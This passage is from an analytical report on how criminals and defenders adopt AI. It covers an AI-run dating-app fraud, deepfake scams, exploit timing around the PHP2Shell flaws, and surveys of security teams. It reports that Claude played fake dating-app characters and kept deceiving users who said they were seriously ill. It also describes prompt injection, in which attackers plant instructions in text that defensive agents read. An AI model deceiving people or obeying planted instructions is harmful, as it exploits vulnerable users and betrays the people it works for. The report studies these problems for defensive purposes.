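The largest fraud operation that Anthropic describes used chatbots rather than agents. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that promised real people, but about three in four profiles were AI characters. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The characters sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person.

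Claude helped write the apps and played the characters. Ordinary software generated fake likes and visitors, and tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Hired workers took the video calls, which Claude could not do. Users had to buy coins to keep chatting, so the studio presumably made money, although Anthropic gives no total. The model's guardrails did little because each conversation looked like one on an ordinary role-playing app.

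Victims' reports give some idea of losses from fraud. In 22,364 AI-related complaints to the FBI for 2025, victims reported losing $893 million. That averages about $40,000 per complaint, though a few very large losses could have pushed the average well above what most victims lost.

TRM Labs, which has more recent data, reports that losses to scams using deepfakes (AI-made imitations of a real person's face or voice) were 3.6 times as high in the part of 2026 it covers as in all of 2025. It also reports that losses to AI scams rose about 400-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but warns that this increase depends on a tiny starting figure and one very large report.

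The share of scam reports in which AI was part of the fraud has grown about 13-fold since 2022. Total mentions of AI in these reports grew about 25-fold, but many came from victims who had used ChatGPT to check whether something was a scam.

Deepfakes also help criminals turn stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Cryptocurrency exchanges often ask new customers to show their face on camera, and a criminal who passes this check with a deepfake can open an account in someone else's name. TRM found a seller offering a fake face for about $500 and a year's deepfake service for about $3,000.

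### TRM's adoption index

TRM combined evidence of this kind into an index of how far criminals have adopted AI. It covers four kinds of crime involving cryptocurrency and gives each a score from 0 to 100, based on three questions:

1. What share of the crime involves AI?
2. How many stages of the crime use it, from choosing victims to cashing out?
3. How advanced is the use, from simple text to autonomous systems?

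TRM weights the answers and combines them into a single score, using its own data, published sources and its specialists' judgement. It scores each year separately and counts a capability only if a source from that time shows it existed. The overall score rose from 28 in 2024 to 54 in 2026, or about 39% a year.

| Crime | TRM's stage | What TRM found |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | Mature | AI in nearly every stage, especially lures and conversations |
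| Hacking and state theft | Emerging | Fake identities, deception of employees and searches for flaws |
| Ransomware | Emerging | AI from choosing targets to negotiating, but not in laundering |
| Drugs and darknet markets | Horizon (the earliest stage) | Mostly advertising images; buyers distrust markets that look AI-made |

The index combines scores for how common AI is, the number of stages and sophistication, so a score of 54 doesn't mean that 54% of these crimes use AI. The index could almost double because of a handful of new cases, even if AI became no more common. In an invented example, a crime scores 5 for how common AI is and 40 for each of the other two measures. With equal weights, its index is (5 + 40 + 40) / 3 ≈ 28. If a few offenders then try more advanced methods at more stages, the last two scores might rise to 80, which would raise the index to (5 + 80 + 80) / 3 = 55.

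The index is based partly on published cases described above, including the extortion of 17 organisations and JadePuffer, so it does not independently confirm that such attacks are common. TRM also cites the rise in the FBI's figures for cryptocurrency investment scams as an example of AI's influence, but those losses include scams that used no AI.

TRM sells software for investigating financial crime, so it benefits if customers think criminals are adopting AI quickly. This makes its less dramatic findings more persuasive. It reports that total ransom payments were flat or falling in 2025, that criminals were not using AI to launder ransoms, and that fully autonomous attacks were still early experiments.

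### Why are the forums quieter?

The timing of the studies explains some of the difference. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of agents running criminal businesses in forum posts up to the end of 2025, whereas JadePuffer, the reported ARTEX attacks and most of the other cases date from 2026. But they kept reading the forums until July 2026 and still found agents mostly doing routine work. The extortion of 17 organisations had also happened a year earlier, so agents could already carry out such attacks during part of the period studied.

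That case shows that criminals were using agents for extortion by August 2025, nine months after Stein's record of agent tools begins. Routine misuse is harder to date. By August 2026, several unconnected groups were using agents to break into companies and steal data. If that counts as routine, the misuse lag for this kind of crime is at most 21 months. There is no comparable date for fraud, because most of the evidence is about chatbots and deepfakes rather than agents.

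There is better evidence that the studies observed different people. Most members of open forums are hobbyists or run small schemes, while the ShinyHunters affiliates belonged to an established extortion business. Members of vetted forums had also discussed more ambitious uses of agents than members of open forums had.

Skilled attackers may have had little reason to look for agents to buy on a forum. The security company ZeroFox saw a boom in criminal chatbots and stolen AI accounts in the first half of 2026, but found no one selling complete kits for attacks by agents. Anthropic found several groups using attack programs that anyone could download for free.

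Rare but severe cases account for much of the remaining difference. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are not typical misuse. One affiliate's break-in exposed data from about 200 organisations, but a study of offenders would count that affiliate as one person. The 832 accounts look more like the forums, because most account holders used AI to prepare attacks and only a few used it inside a victim's network.

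The sources disagree about beginners. Forum members with little skill complained that AI was no use to them, while Guru and colleagues saw more low-skilled users attempting live attacks. Both may be right, because beginners who fail ask for help on forums and those who make progress are more likely to get banned. But Anthropic judges a user's skill from activity on its own service, and nobody has followed a group of beginners to see how many succeed.

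The companies that publish these reports also have something to gain. Sysdig and Check Point sell protection against the attacks they describe, and Anthropic can present itself as powerful and vigilant. These incentives probably affect which cases they choose and how they describe them. For example, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says that AI has gone from assistant to operator, although most of the banned accounts used AI for preparation.

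Commercial incentives don't explain these cases well. A company inventing cases to impress customers would have been tempted to include a ransom payment. Sysdig published the attacker's code with times to the second, so other specialists can examine its reasoning. Anthropic's reports are harder to check because it keeps the underlying conversations private, but they contain embarrassing admissions, such as Claude continuing to deceive dating-app users who said they were seriously ill.

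## Who is winning the race to find and fix software flaws?

The agent behind JadePuffer got in through a known flaw in someone else's software. Attacks on software flaws are better documented than most crimes, because software makers date their fixes and security companies record the first attacks they see. Researchers can therefore compare how quickly attackers and defenders act across hundreds of cases, though the records rarely show whether the attackers were criminals or spies.

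### The life of a flaw

A flaw usually starts as a programmer's mistake and can sit unnoticed for years. Someone well-meaning who finds it tells the software's maker privately, and they agree on a date to disclose it to the public. Until then, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret, an arrangement called an embargo. Meanwhile, the maker writes a patch, a correction to the software that protects only the people who install it.

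A criminal who finds a software flaw first has no reason to tell the maker. A flaw that attackers use before a patch exists is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Attackers can also find a flaw by comparing the software before and after it is patched. Releasing a patch therefore starts a race between users installing it and attackers writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw.

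### How fast is each side?

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a yearly report from Google's incident-response business, gives the average number of days between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation of the flaw. The series goes back to 2018, and the table adds figures from Mandiant's earlier reports.

| Period | Average days from patch to exploitation |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
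| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | below 0 |
| 2025 | −7 |

Most of the fall happened by 2023, before Stein's record of agent tools begins, so agents can't have caused it.

A few very early attacks can make the average negative even when most attacks come after the patch. The average therefore can't show that attackers now routinely strike before a patch is available, which is the conclusion drawn from it in *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026), a commentary by the security consultancy Suzu Labs. In an invented example, attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it. The average is (9 × 10 − 160) / 10 = −7 days, even though users had ten days to install nine of the ten patches.

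Averages like this also leave out nearly all flaws, because nobody exploits them. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) covers newly disclosed flaws rated 7 or higher on a ten-point severity scale. The security company confirmed that attackers exploited 146 of these flaws in 2025, up from 71 in 2024, but that was only 0.8% of the total.

Rapid7 also measured how long after publication exploited flaws entered the US government's catalogue of flaws under attack. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5 in a year, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. The mean is much higher because a few flaws took months. Rapid7's figures are positive while Mandiant's is negative because officials can hardly list a flaw before anyone has published it. Some of the fall may be because officials now update the catalogue faster.

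Defenders' records are less complete. Veracode, a company that scans the software its customers write, reported that flaws took an average of 59 days to fix in 2010, 171 days about a decade later and 252 days in 2025. That average includes only flaws that were fixed, so a company that clears out its oldest flaws raises its own figure. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* measured how quickly organisations install other companies' patches. It found that they took about 55 days to deal with half of the flaws in the US catalogue, even though attackers are known to use those flaws.

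### A criminal zero-day made with AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit got past the second login check, such as a code from a phone, on a popular tool for managing computer systems. The attacker still needed a valid username and password.

Google attributes the exploit to AI mainly because the code had textbook formatting, detailed help menus, long tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score for the flaw. Google doesn't think the criminals used its own model, Gemini.

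The style of the exploit code is good evidence that a model wrote it, but a person could have found the flaw and asked a model only for help in exploiting it. Google has a separate reason to think AI helped find the flaw. Conventional testing tools are good at finding mistakes that crash a program, but this flaw didn't cause a crash. A developer had written an exception into the program that contradicted its login rule, and language models are good at noticing such contradictions.

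Google told the maker about the flaw, and a patch followed. Google says only that this may have prevented the planned mass attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' mistakes in implementing the exploit probably also hindered them, so the attack might have failed even if Google had missed the flaw.

John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, thinks there are probably many more such cases. Google could easily have missed some, because a criminal can remove much of the evidence by deleting the explanations from the code. But for the same reason, nobody can say how many there are.

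AI may help attackers more with flaws that are already public than with undiscovered ones. Google saw a North Korean state group send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check that exploits for them worked. An attacker with many working exploits doesn't need a zero-day if victims take weeks to install patches.

### What defenders' AI has found

In June 2026, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits began using AI to find and fix flaws in open-source software. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), dozens of engineers found hundreds of bugs in the first week. They proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 reports across 19 projects. SecurityWeek reported that more than 30 projects had signed up, including the programming languages Python and Go.

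These figures measure work done rather than attacks prevented. Maintainers still have to accept a proposed change, and users have to install it. Attackers might never have found or wanted many of the bugs.

Maintainers have limited time to check reports and fix flaws. Between July and mid-October 2026, the security team for the programming language PHP published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to check and group reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

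### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers patched two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. Much of this history comes from the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

A human developer found the first signs of one flaw in 2024 while fixing something else. Nobody could show how to exploit it, and each possible fix risked breaking other software. The security team made decisions by consensus, couldn't agree on a fix, and repeatedly stopped and restarted the work. The flaw went unfixed for about two years, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

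The security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit on 30 July 2026 and on 11 August reported a way to take over a server through flaws in PHP. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz followed on 24 August. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), Wiz's own account, describes the chain of steps needed to exploit the flaws as close to the limit of what human researchers could manage. Defenders had scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but the PHP Foundation doesn't credit that scan with finding the flaws. A scan that finds nothing may therefore be weak evidence that software is safe.

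From 11 August the foundation made the fix its top priority, and it arranged for large web hosts to get patches before the public. The embargo began to fail on 20 October, two days before the planned release, when the flaws' official identification numbers started circulating online. A forum user later admitted to breaking the embargo by accident, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The foundation also blamed Chainguard, a software supplier that had shipped the fixes to its customers early. The patches came out on 21 October.

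Sources disagree on whether attackers began exploiting the php2shell flaws before patches were released. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October. Chainguard's chief executive cited such reports to justify shipping early, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that the reports don't hold up. If the reports are right, some attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves.

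The best-documented break-ins came two days after the patches. A suspected Chinese group used one of the flaws against firewalls, the devices that filter traffic into a company's network. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that the group found about 19,000 firewalls online, narrowed them to 240 targets and broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) puts the total at 25. On all but two of the firewalls, the attackers only left themselves a way back in. They had installed Claude Code and set up a hacking tool that ran on Chinese models, so AI probably helped, but people may have made the main decisions. The group's interest in government networks suggests they were spies rather than criminals.

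Some early reports of attacks were wrong. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that attackers had used the flaws to break into a European government agency, but later withdrew the claim. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) includes the retraction.

The table shows how much the result depends on which dates are used.

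| Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Calif's report (11 August) | Patches (21 October) | 71 |
| First reported attempts (17 October) | Patches (21 October) | 4 |
| Patches (21 October) | Main firewall break-ins begin (23 October) | 2 |

By Mandiant's measure, the time to exploitation would be −4 days if the disputed attempts count and +2 days if only the firewall break-ins count.

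The feared wave of website hacks had not happened by the end of October. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, attributes this to the embargo, which held long enough to protect the largest hosts, and to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Sanabria, a security practitioner, found that none of the public exploits seemed to work, but warned that this was weak evidence about the exploits criminals held privately. According to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, no WordPress site was known to have been hacked, but more than 22.6 million systems were still potentially exposed.

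The patches didn't end the problem. Someone disclosed another PHP flaw on 23 October, 27 days before the official fix was due on 19 November. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP patched seven critical flaws that day, including one left by an incomplete October fix. Another flaw, reported four days later, reopened the original line of attack. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether October had been an emergency or an overreaction. The lack of mass attacks doesn't settle the question, because defenders who patch in time can appear to have overreacted.

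### When patching causes the outage

Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the PHP patches. This defensive measure, rather than an attack, caused the outages at those sites.

A faulty update can do far more damage. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update changed how the product recognised attacks rather than fixing a flaw, but CrowdStrike had sent it to all its customers at once to protect them quickly.

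Rapid7's figures show why rushing every patch is a poor policy. If attackers exploit 0.8% of serious flaws, a company that rushes all the patches will rush 125 for each flaw that attackers exploit. If one rushed patch in a hundred breaks something (an invented rate), the company would cause more than one failure for every exploited flaw it fixed. It does better to rush only the patches for flaws that attackers are exploiting and test the rest. OpenAI advises organisations to protect a system in other ways when they can't patch it without disrupting essential services.

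### Does AI favour defenders in the end?

The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in 2019 that software that finds flaws would eventually help defenders more than attackers. Both can search released software, but only its maker can search it before release, when there are no users to attack. Fixing a flaw at that stage protects every future customer without anyone having to install a patch. An attacker who finds a flaw gets one way in and may lose it as soon as someone else reports it.

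A simple model shows why searching before release matters so much. If attackers find flaws at rate *a* and defenders at rate *d*, and neither learns from the other, the chance that attackers find a given flaw first is:

P(attackers first) = a / (a + d)

If defenders find flaws four times as fast as attackers, attackers will find a given flaw first one time in five. If AI then doubles both rates, that chance stays the same. AI changes the odds only if it helps one side more, for example because developers give defenders early access to new models. Before software is released, however, attackers find flaws at a rate close to zero, so defenders find almost all of them first.

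The usual reply is that finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges this and points out that maintainers have to deal with more reports in the same limited time. Companies take even longer to install the patches. Suppose a company receives 100 important patches a year and takes 55 days on average to install each one. At any moment it has 100 × 55 / 365 ≈ 15 known flaws still unpatched. If AI raises the number of patches to 400 and the company still takes 55 days to install each one, it has about 60. To get back to 15, it would have to install each patch in about two weeks.

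In this example AI makes the company less safe even though defenders found every flaw, because attackers can study each new patch to locate the flaw it fixes. The effect should fade as defenders run out of old flaws, but nobody knows how many there are. Some products will never get the fix. Sanabria mentions that 12-year-old home routers contain PHP, and many owners have probably never updated theirs. New software also brings new flaws, so the number left to find shrinks only if makers search new software thoroughly before release.

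Both sides of this argument can be right about different software. A company that runs a website on its own servers can find flaws in the code and fix them for every user in an afternoon. The maker of a firewall or a router has to wait for customers to install the fix or replace their old devices.

So far, defenders look stronger at finding flaws and weaker at closing them. In the PHP case, they had demonstrated an attack 67 days before the first reported attempt by anyone else. Google's report describes a single zero-day that criminals made with AI, whereas defenders found hundreds of bugs in one week. That comparison overstates defenders' lead, because they publish what they find while criminals hide it. The evidence that defenders are slow to install patches all comes from 2025 or earlier, except for the millions of PHP systems still exposed in October.

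There is no sign yet that defenders' AI has reduced the number of flaws that attackers exploit. Rapid7's count doubled in 2025, before defenders began the large searches of 2026, though better detection may explain part of the rise. If those searches work, the share of serious flaws that attackers exploit should start to fall, first in software that its maker can update without waiting for customers.

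## How quickly are defenders taking up AI agents?

Patches and alerts pile up largely because a person has to deal with each one. Agents could do some of that work, so faster adoption by security teams may shorten the time that known weaknesses go unfixed. Most adoption figures come from surveys by companies that sell security products, and they vary widely depending on whether they count teams that own an agent, are trying one out, or let one act without approval.

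### Corporate security teams

Large companies usually have a security operations centre, a team that reviews automated alerts and decides which ones matter. According to CIO Dive, a survey of 649 practitioners for Crogl, which sells AI agents, found that companies received an average of 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them.

Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, a security vendor's survey of more than 1,500 people, found that 67% had agentic AI among their security products. Only 14% said AI in their operations centre could act without a person's approval, while 70% let it act with approval. Among heads of security, 18% reported autonomous action, compared with 9% of threat analysts, who work more closely with the tools. Darktrace suspects that executives are more susceptible to marketing and that some respondents confuse different types of AI.

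Another vendor, Flashpoint, found much lower use, with 25% of the security teams it surveyed actively using agentic AI (Palmer, 2026, *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*). *Can businesses trust autonomous AI to defend them from cyber threats?* (Sandle, 2026) describes the survey as covering threat intelligence, the work of tracking who might attack and how, so a team whose agent only sorts alerts might have answered no. Darktrace's figure may also include respondents who own an agent that nobody has switched on.

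The SANS Institute sells security training rather than detection software, though vendors sponsor its surveys. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of 444 practitioners used some kind of AI, but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow. The rest used it informally, often with nobody checking the results. In a separate SANS survey of 536 practitioners, 27% considered their use of AI mature (SANS, 2026).

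| What the security team does | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a product with agentic AI | 67% | Darktrace (vendor) |
| Is piloting an agent | 20% | Flashpoint (vendor), in Palmer |
| Actively uses an agent | 25% | Flashpoint (vendor), in Palmer |
| Has AI of any kind in a defined workflow | 36% | Crowley |
| Lets AI act without approval | 14% | Darktrace (vendor) |

*Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) describes a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI, in which 39% of respondents used AI for autonomous investigations. This is consistent with the 14%, because an agent can classify an alert as genuine and leave a person to block the intruder.

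Some companies have become more cautious. Among companies with autonomous agents, the share that let them change live systems after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*). Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect a different mix of respondents.

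### Banks and their regulators

Financial firms have gone further. Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 financial technology companies and 149 traditional institutions worldwide for the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*. Of these firms, 52% were adopting agentic AI, including 29% that were still piloting it and 23% that were past the pilot stage. Adoption was 57% among the technology companies and 45% among the traditional institutions. Technology companies made up more than half the sample, so the overall figure probably overstates adoption at the banks where most people keep their money.

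Most of these agents may not be used to fight crime. In the same survey, 58% of firms were piloting or already using AI to detect fraud, but "AI" here includes the statistical models that card companies have used to score payments since the 1990s.

CIO Dive also reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. That is 58% of all the firms, four times the share of security teams that let AI act without approval. Both figures can be right if banks let agents handle routine paperwork but want a person to decide whether to freeze an account. Such figures also depend heavily on what counts as autonomy. An older survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that 75% of firms used AI. About 55% of the uses involved automated decisions, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

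Regulators lag behind the firms they supervise in adopting AI. Garvey and colleagues found that 48% of 130 financial authorities were only exploring AI or not using it. About 27% were at least piloting it to supervise firms' anti-money-laundering controls.

### Phone networks, platforms and police

Phone networks and online platforms usually announce how many calls or advertisements they have blocked, but these counts don't show whether they used an agent. The British network O2 came closer to using one in November 2024, when it introduced Daisy, an AI voice that poses as an elderly woman to keep fraudsters on the phone.

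Police adoption is the hardest to measure. In *Facing the Future of Crime*, Bowers and Johnson describe British policing as historically ill prepared for new technology but give no adoption rate. They quote a parliamentary committee that blamed officers' outdated equipment on a "complete lack of coordination and leadership". Britain appointed its first police chief scientific adviser in 2021.

### How defenders compare with other businesses

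In December 2026, 25.0% of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Census Bureau asks whether a business has used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks, so a business that drafts adverts with a chatbot counts.

Other measures give much higher figures. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp, in which 55.9% of businesses paid for an AI product in September, though Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American companies. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) found that 69% of firms in four countries used AI, but the executives surveyed used it themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

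Security teams are much more likely to use AI than the businesses in the Census survey, even allowing for their employers' size. Companies big enough to have a security operations centre are also the most likely to use AI elsewhere, so it is fairer to compare security teams with firms that have at least 250 employees. About 41% of those firms used AI in October 2026, compared with 79% of the practitioners in the SANS survey. The Census question doesn't separate agents from other AI, so we can't make the same comparison for agents.

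### What slows defenders down

A defender's agent does harm when it blocks something legitimate. Suppose four (an invented figure) of a company's 4,330 daily alerts are real attacks. If an agent acts alone and misjudges 1% of the harmless alerts, it will block about 43 legitimate users or programs a day, more than ten for every real attack. One of Flashpoint's respondents said an agent that is "confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow". A fraudster, by contrast, loses very little when an agent bungles 1% of its messages.

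Lack of staff is a bigger obstacle for corporate teams than lack of money. Half of Flashpoint's respondents expected their security budgets to grow, and none expected a cut. Crowley found that the shortage of skilled people was the main operational challenge, and that companies approve new technology faster than new positions. Teams need those people to check an agent's conclusions. *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, another vendor's survey, found that 46% of teams that had built their own AI tools later scrapped or replaced them (Kohgadai, 2026).

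Procurement also takes longer than companies expect. For three years in a row, more security teams told SANS they would move their operations centre to the cloud within a year than did. The 35% of teams that told Flashpoint they were considering agents for the next one to two years may be similarly optimistic.

Banks have to explain their decisions. Customers can complain if an agent freezes their account, and the regulator may hold the bank responsible for the agent's mistake. In Garvey and colleagues' survey, 78% of regulators considered it important or critical that firms can explain what their AI does, but only half the firms had adopted methods for this. Poor data held back 49% of traditional institutions and 34% of financial technology companies. An agent can't follow stolen money across accounts if the records are in old systems that don't connect.

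Phone companies can detect that a number makes thousands of short calls, but privacy laws limit how much they can listen to those calls. If they block calls too readily, they may cut off a hospital that rings many patients. Police need evidence that courts will accept, which is hard to provide if nobody can explain how an agent found it. Financial regulators most often mentioned a lack of training as an obstacle, and 46% used no cloud computing, which many commercial agents depend on.

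Defensive agents can also be attacked through what they read. They have to process phishing emails, malicious code and other material written by attackers, who can hide instructions in it. A language model may follow these instructions as if they came from its owner. JadePuffer's agent was vulnerable to the same trick when it reacted to text someone had planted for it. A deceived agent does the most damage if it can change accounts or switch off protections, so it is reasonable to require human approval for those steps. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, but only 49% could audit every action.

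### What offenders are spared, and what they lack

An offender doesn't need approval from a purchasing department or a data protection officer, or have to explain decisions to a regulator. Someone attacking many companies can also tolerate failure, since one successful break-in may pay for hundreds of attempts.

Offenders lack many things that legitimate businesses rely on, including outside finance and suppliers they can sue. A bank that finds a good agent can sign a contract for it and train its staff, whereas a gang whose AI account is closed without warning may have to rebuild its method around another model within weeks. This makes it hard for the gang to turn a successful experiment into routine work.

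### Does defensive AI reduce crime?

The most common evidence is users' own estimates. Kohgadai reports that 72% of teams running AI cut the time they spent investigating alerts by at least a quarter. But SANS found that 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings in AI for detecting and responding to threats, up from 45% in 2025. Teams may have found more faults because they were using AI for harder work.

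A few studies have measured performance:

| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance (2025), for Dropzone AI | 148 analysts investigated test alerts with or without an AI agent | 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate with the agent |
| Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), at Microsoft | Compared real security teams before and after they adopted an AI assistant | Incidents resolved 30% faster |
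| IBM (2025) | Compared 600 organisations that had suffered a breach | Heavy users of AI and automation found and contained breaches 80 days sooner |
| Adams and colleagues (2024) | Randomised trial of AI-drafted reports in an American police department | No time saved on writing reports |

Only the first of the four studies tested an agent, and it used prepared alerts in a laboratory. The Microsoft and IBM results come from real incidents, but companies that adopt AI early may also have better staff and larger budgets. The organisations behind these three studies sell the products concerned or worked for a company that does. The police trial has the strongest design and found no benefit, but it tested a drafting tool and did not measure whether officers solved more cases.

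None of these studies counted crimes prevented. The Indian phone company Airtel came closer in September 2025, when it publicised government figures on fraud among its customers. Financial losses fell by 69% and cybercrime complaints by 14% between September 2024, just before Airtel introduced AI warnings about suspicious calls, and June 2025. Because losses fell much more than complaints, a few very costly cases may have driven the drop. The comparison is also between two single months and has no control group.

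### Do criminals still lag behind industry?

The claim that defenders adopt AI faster than criminals goes back to the security company Trend Micro. SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024) quotes Trend Micro researchers, who said in May 2024 that criminal adoption was "lagging way, way behind industry adoption". They thought criminals had little reason to risk a new method when the old ones worked, and that criminals were reluctant to use services that could identify them.

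Trend Micro compared criminals with industry in general, whereas the headline compared them with defenders. Industry adoption includes uses that don't protect anyone from fraud, such as marketing staff using chatbots. Trend Micro also made the claim before agents were widely available, and its researchers expected criminals to use AI more later.

By 2026, the claim that criminals take up AI later than legitimate users no longer held for writing software, since forum members had started coding with Claude about as early as the software industry. The claim also looks out of date for break-ins by skilled groups. Several such groups let agents do most of the technical work in 2026, while most security teams still required a person to approve an agent's actions.

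More recently, vendors have overstated how far attackers have adopted AI. Flashpoint's *Navigating AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) says attacks have moved from human-led campaigns to AI-driven exploitation at machine speed. Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026) says adversaries already use agents and defenders mostly don't, but Strike48, which sells defensive agents, surveyed 100 security leaders and no adversaries. Most of the accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse were still using AI to prepare attacks, and few members of open forums used AI for more than coding and routine administration.

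Trend Micro's claim therefore still fits most offenders, as far as anyone can tell, but not the most capable ones. Nobody has a figure for the share of criminals who use agents to compare with the 25% of security teams in Flashpoint's survey. Comparing a few advanced gangs with the average company makes defenders look slower to adopt agents than they are.

### Who the average leaves out

The Census average combines businesses whose AI use differs widely by size and sector. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charts the figures by size up to October 2026. AI use was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 21.1% among those with five to nine. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant growth in AI use between December and May among firms with fewer than 20 employees. In May, about 34%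 of finance and insurance businesses used AI, compared with 14% of retailers.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyses Census data from the winter of 2025–26, found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

Suppose an economy has 20 firms of 1,000 people and 80 firms of ten, and 15 of the large firms and ten of the small ones use defensive agents. They make up 25% of firms but employ 73% of workers. If the other five large firms adopt agents, the share of workers covered rises to 97%, but 70 of the 80 small firms still have no agents. An offender who can attack any firm with little effort will turn to those 70, much as phone cloners moved to towns where the small carriers had no defences.

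A shop with six employees has no security operations centre and nobody to check an agent's conclusions. Its protection comes mostly from its bank, email provider and phone network, and business surveys don't measure how good that protection is. The surveys also leave out households, including the targets of romance scams. A bank's agent might stop a payment to a scammer even if the customer doesn't use AI, but only if the bank lets the agent hold the payment or has someone available to approve the hold before the money leaves.

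## How can the lag for AI agents be forecast?

Surveys and forum studies show who uses agents at one moment. A forecast also needs an account of how use spreads from the first few people to the rest. Economists have a well-tested model of this spread, but they built it for products with countable sales. There is no way to count the criminals who use agents, so a forecast also has to rely on evidence from older crimes and on judgement.

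### How a new method spreads

The sociologist Everett Rogers set out the standard theory of how innovations spread in his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*. People hear about a new method, form an opinion of it, decide whether to adopt it, put it to use, and later keep it or drop it. As Dupont and colleagues explain, Rogers called the first 2.5% of people to adopt innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the next 34% the late majority, and the last 16% laggards. A graph of total adoption over time is therefore S-shaped, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end.

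Rogers thought the speed of adoption depended on five factors: how much better the method is than the old one, how well it fits what people already do, how hard it is to use, how easily they can try it, and whether they can see it working for others. A public health paper, *Exploring Perceptions of Colorectal Cancer and Fecal Immunochemical Testing Among African Americans*, reports that these factors explain 49% to 87% of the variation in adoption rates. Criminologists have rarely used the theory, so nobody knows whether it works as well for offenders.

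Offenders can easily try agents, because anyone can rent one for a monthly fee. Seeing other offenders' results is harder, because a fraudster who earns well with an agent has reason to keep quiet. Dupont and colleagues add that offenders distrust one another, work on short-lived projects and often give up efficiency for safety. Hughes and colleagues note that new criminal methods have no protection while they are still unprofitable, and that news of them spreads poorly. These factors should slow imitation, but the Hyundai and Kia thefts show that offenders can copy a method within months once it is public and simple.

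### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass turned the theory into an equation:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual users who have adopted so far, and dF/dt is how fast that share is growing. Only the remaining 1 − F can still adopt. They do so at a rate p on their own initiative, plus a rate qF by imitation, which rises as there are more users to copy. If nobody has adopted at the start, the solution is the following, as set out by Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*:

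F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

Suppose defenders are more willing to try agents unprompted, but offenders copy one another faster. To illustrate this with invented figures, let defenders have p = 0.03 and q = 0.5, and offenders p = 0.01 and q = 1.0, with time in years. For offenders after two years, (p + q)t is 2.02 and e^(−2.02) is 0.1327, so F = 0.8673 / (1 + 100 × 0.1327), or 6.1%.

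| Year | Offenders | Defenders |
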